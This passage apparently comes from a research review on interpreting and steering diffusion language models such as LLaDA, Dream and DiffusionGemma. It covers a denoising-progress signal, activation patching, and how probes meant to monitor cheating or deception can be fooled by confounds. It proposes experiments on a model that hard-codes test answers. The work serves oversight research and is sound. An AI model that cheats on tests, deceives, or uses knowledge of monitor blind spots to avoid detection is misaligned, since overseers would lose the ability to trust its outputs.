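One reason is that a probe's weights aim to separate two classes, and the direction that separates them best needn't be the one in which they differ most. If the activations of both classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance Σ (a table of how the coordinates vary and vary together), the best weights are

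w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes. Suppose the averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. The weights are then 1 and 0.01. The probe all but ignores the second coordinate because it is so noisy, and steering with the weights barely moves it. If the model's later layers read the attribute from the second coordinate, the probe works and the steering fails.

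The timing of an intervention also matters. Zhou and colleagues tracked when the features for each attribute became active during generation. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in the sentiment features came in the first eighth of the run, while topic and style were more spread out. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter, which the researchers attribute to its autoregressive origin. Steering LLaDA mainly while an attribute was forming gave somewhat weaker control than steering it throughout (84.8% versus 95.0%) but better fluency (2.97 versus 2.56). A test that intervenes at the wrong steps could therefore miss a direction the model does use.

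### The models keep track of their progress

LLaDA and Dream never receive the number of the current denoising step, but they can work out roughly how far along they are from how much of the response is still masked. *Subliminal Clocks*, published in July 2026, examined whether they represent this and whether it affects their output. It measured progress as

τ = 1 − (masked tokens / response length)

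so a 100-token response with 30 masks left has a τ of 0.7.

Small neural networks trained as probes could estimate τ from the vector of a single token, whether the token was masked or visible. They explained more than half of the variance in τ at every layer of LLaDA. Linear probes also worked in the early and middle layers, but in the last layers they were no better than guessing the average. An overseer who used only linear probes might wrongly conclude that the last layers contain no information about τ.

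To steer the signal, the researchers divided progress into 100 levels and calculated the average activation μ at each level for every layer. Then they swapped the average for the current level with the average for another:

new h = h − μ(current level) + μ(target level)

The interventions were at layer 29 of LLaDA and layer 25 of Dream. When the target was later than the true level, the models became more confident in their predictions, and when it was earlier, they became less confident. The further the target was from the true level, the more the predictions changed. Random vectors of the same length changed LLaDA's predictions about half as much and had no consistent effect on its confidence.

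The effect on task scores, in per cent, differed greatly between the two models:

| Model and task | No steering | Steered to the start | Steered to the middle | Steered to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, grade-school maths | 84.3 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| LLaDA, Python programming | 44.5 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| LLaDA, yes-or-no questions | 69.5 | 63.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| Dream, grade-school maths | 68.8 | 51.6 | 59.5 | 23.1 |
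| Dream, Python programming | 35.0 | 28.0 | 35.0 | 23.8 |
| Dream, yes-or-no questions | 68.3 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 68.3 |

Dream did so badly on maths when steering continued to the end mainly because it wrote the end-of-response marker too early. Once one such marker appears, the model tends to fill everything after it with more of them.

This is better evidence that the model normally uses the signal than most steering experiments provide, because the vector swapped in is the average of activations the model itself produces at another stage. But these averages include everything that changes as text fills in. Based on Dream's early endings, the researchers suspect that the signal also reflects which words are likely at each stage and isn't a pure counter.

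The effect of steering at an early layer mostly disappeared. After steering at layer 6 of LLaDA, the probes' estimates drifted back towards the true value in later layers, unless the target was extreme. The model seems to recompute its progress several times within a single pass, presumably from the masks remaining in its input. A failed intervention at one layer therefore doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the information. An overseer who removed a sign of deception at layer 6 and saw no change in behaviour would have to check whether the sign had returned by layer 20.

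### Why a monitor must allow for progress

A probe for misbehaviour can pick up the progress signal by accident. Suppose researchers label individual drafts as cheating or honest, and 80% of the cheating drafts but only half of the honest ones come from the second half of a run. A probe that knew nothing about cheating and simply scored late drafts above early ones would have an AUC of 0.65:

0.8 × 0.5 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.65

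The first term covers pairs in which only the cheating draft is late, and the second gives half credit for ties. In use, such a probe would raise alarms near the end of every run.

Some studies avoid the problem by design. Chiu and Liu fitted a separate probe at each denoising step. Liu and colleagues gave every step of a run the same label, so LLaDA runs on harmful and harmless prompts cover the same stages. The risk is greatest when the label can change during a run, as it would if a model abandoned a hard-coded answer.

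One remedy is to subtract the average activation for the current stage before fitting the probe. This removes the average effect of progress, but the model may represent cheating differently at different stages, so the AUC is still worth checking at each stage.

Nobody has looked for this signal in DiffusionGemma, which has no masks to count. The model could probably still estimate its progress from its self-conditioning state, which the falling temperature sharpens. Run length could also mislead a probe for cheating. If the model cheated mostly on hard problems, which tend to take more steps, the probe might learn to recognise long runs instead.

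The progress signal also complicates monitors that use the model's confidence. If steering this signal alone makes a model more confident, some of its confidence late in a run may not reflect evidence about the answer. That would fit Lu's finding that LLaDA's confidence grew more than its accuracy as denoising went on.

### Patching facts, and patching across steps

Patching can locate the activations that carry a particular piece of information. In the usual design, researchers run a model on a normal prompt, run it again with a key part hidden, and then restore one activation from the normal run:

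effect = (patched − hidden) / (normal − hidden)

Each term is the probability of the right answer in that run. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 normally, 0.1 with "Eiffel Tower" masked, and 0.45 once one activation is restored, the effect is (0.45 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an effect near 1 means that the restored component is enough to carry the information. The component may still not be necessary, since another might carry the same information.

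Researchers have used this method to locate where diffusion models recall facts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts it by hiding the subject with the model's own mask symbol, because masked models are never given input damaged in any other way, and replicates its findings on Dream. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares four models, some diffusion and some autoregressive, and finds the same two sites in all of them: the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers, and the position of the answer in the upper layers. These results are more informative than a similarity score because they concern what the models use, though only for recalling facts.

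*TimeROME-DLM* (2026) comes closest to patching across denoising steps. It restores activations in LLaDA at one step and measures how much more likely the right answer becomes at later steps. The effect, averaged over only eight facts, was largest at around the first or second of eight steps, in layers 8 to 19. LLaDA passes only tokens from one step to the next, so a patch at step 2 can affect step 5 only by changing which tokens the model writes in the meantime.

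*TimeROME-DLM* copies activations between runs, but nobody seems to have copied them from one denoising step into another. In the square-numbers example, DiffusionGemma favoured 9 at step 4 and later settled on 8. A researcher could copy the late activations at the answer's position into step 4. If the answer immediately changed to 8, the early layers of reasoning text would matter only for producing those activations, and a probe fitted to late steps might also work on early ones. If the answer stayed at 9, the model might represent the answer differently at different steps, or it might have recomputed 9.

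The progress signal would confound this experiment too. An activation from a late step also encodes that the run is nearly over, so copying it could make the model more confident or end its response early. The researcher would need to adjust for the difference between the two steps' average activations and try the same patch with activations from an unrelated problem.

### Nobody has tested deception or cheating

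Interventions so far have targeted moods, topics, writing style, facts, progress, and the letters and palindromes that the Alignment Forum researchers changed in DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning state. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published an intervention on deception or cheating in a diffusion language model. The closest work on a decision is *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, in which Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that refusal in several masked models depends largely on a single direction in activation space. That direction didn't transfer reliably to an autoregressive model.

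Refusal is an easier case than deception because the text shows whether the model has refused, and the prompt usually determines whether it will. For deception, even finding the right direction is difficult. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes Zou and colleagues' honesty direction as coming from the same factual statements paired with opposing instructions, one of them to be honest. The direction may therefore partly represent the instruction. Probes can also confuse lying with negation, a problem that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests for.

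Steering could reveal that researchers have mislabelled a direction in the model's activations. If adding a supposed lying direction makes the model write "not" more often but doesn't make it write more falsehoods, the direction represents negation. If adding it does lead to more falsehoods, the researcher still has to remove it from runs in which the model would otherwise have lied, to test whether the model uses it when lying.

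A convincing experiment on cheating would start with a version of DiffusionGemma that sometimes hard-codes test answers and sometimes solves the same problem honestly. Researchers would fit a direction to the difference in activations between those runs, remove it from new runs, and count how often the model still cheats. They would also have to show that removing random directions has no such effect and that the model can still program. If cheating stopped only when they removed the direction during the first few denoising steps, monitoring would need to cover those steps, before any cheating appeared in the text.
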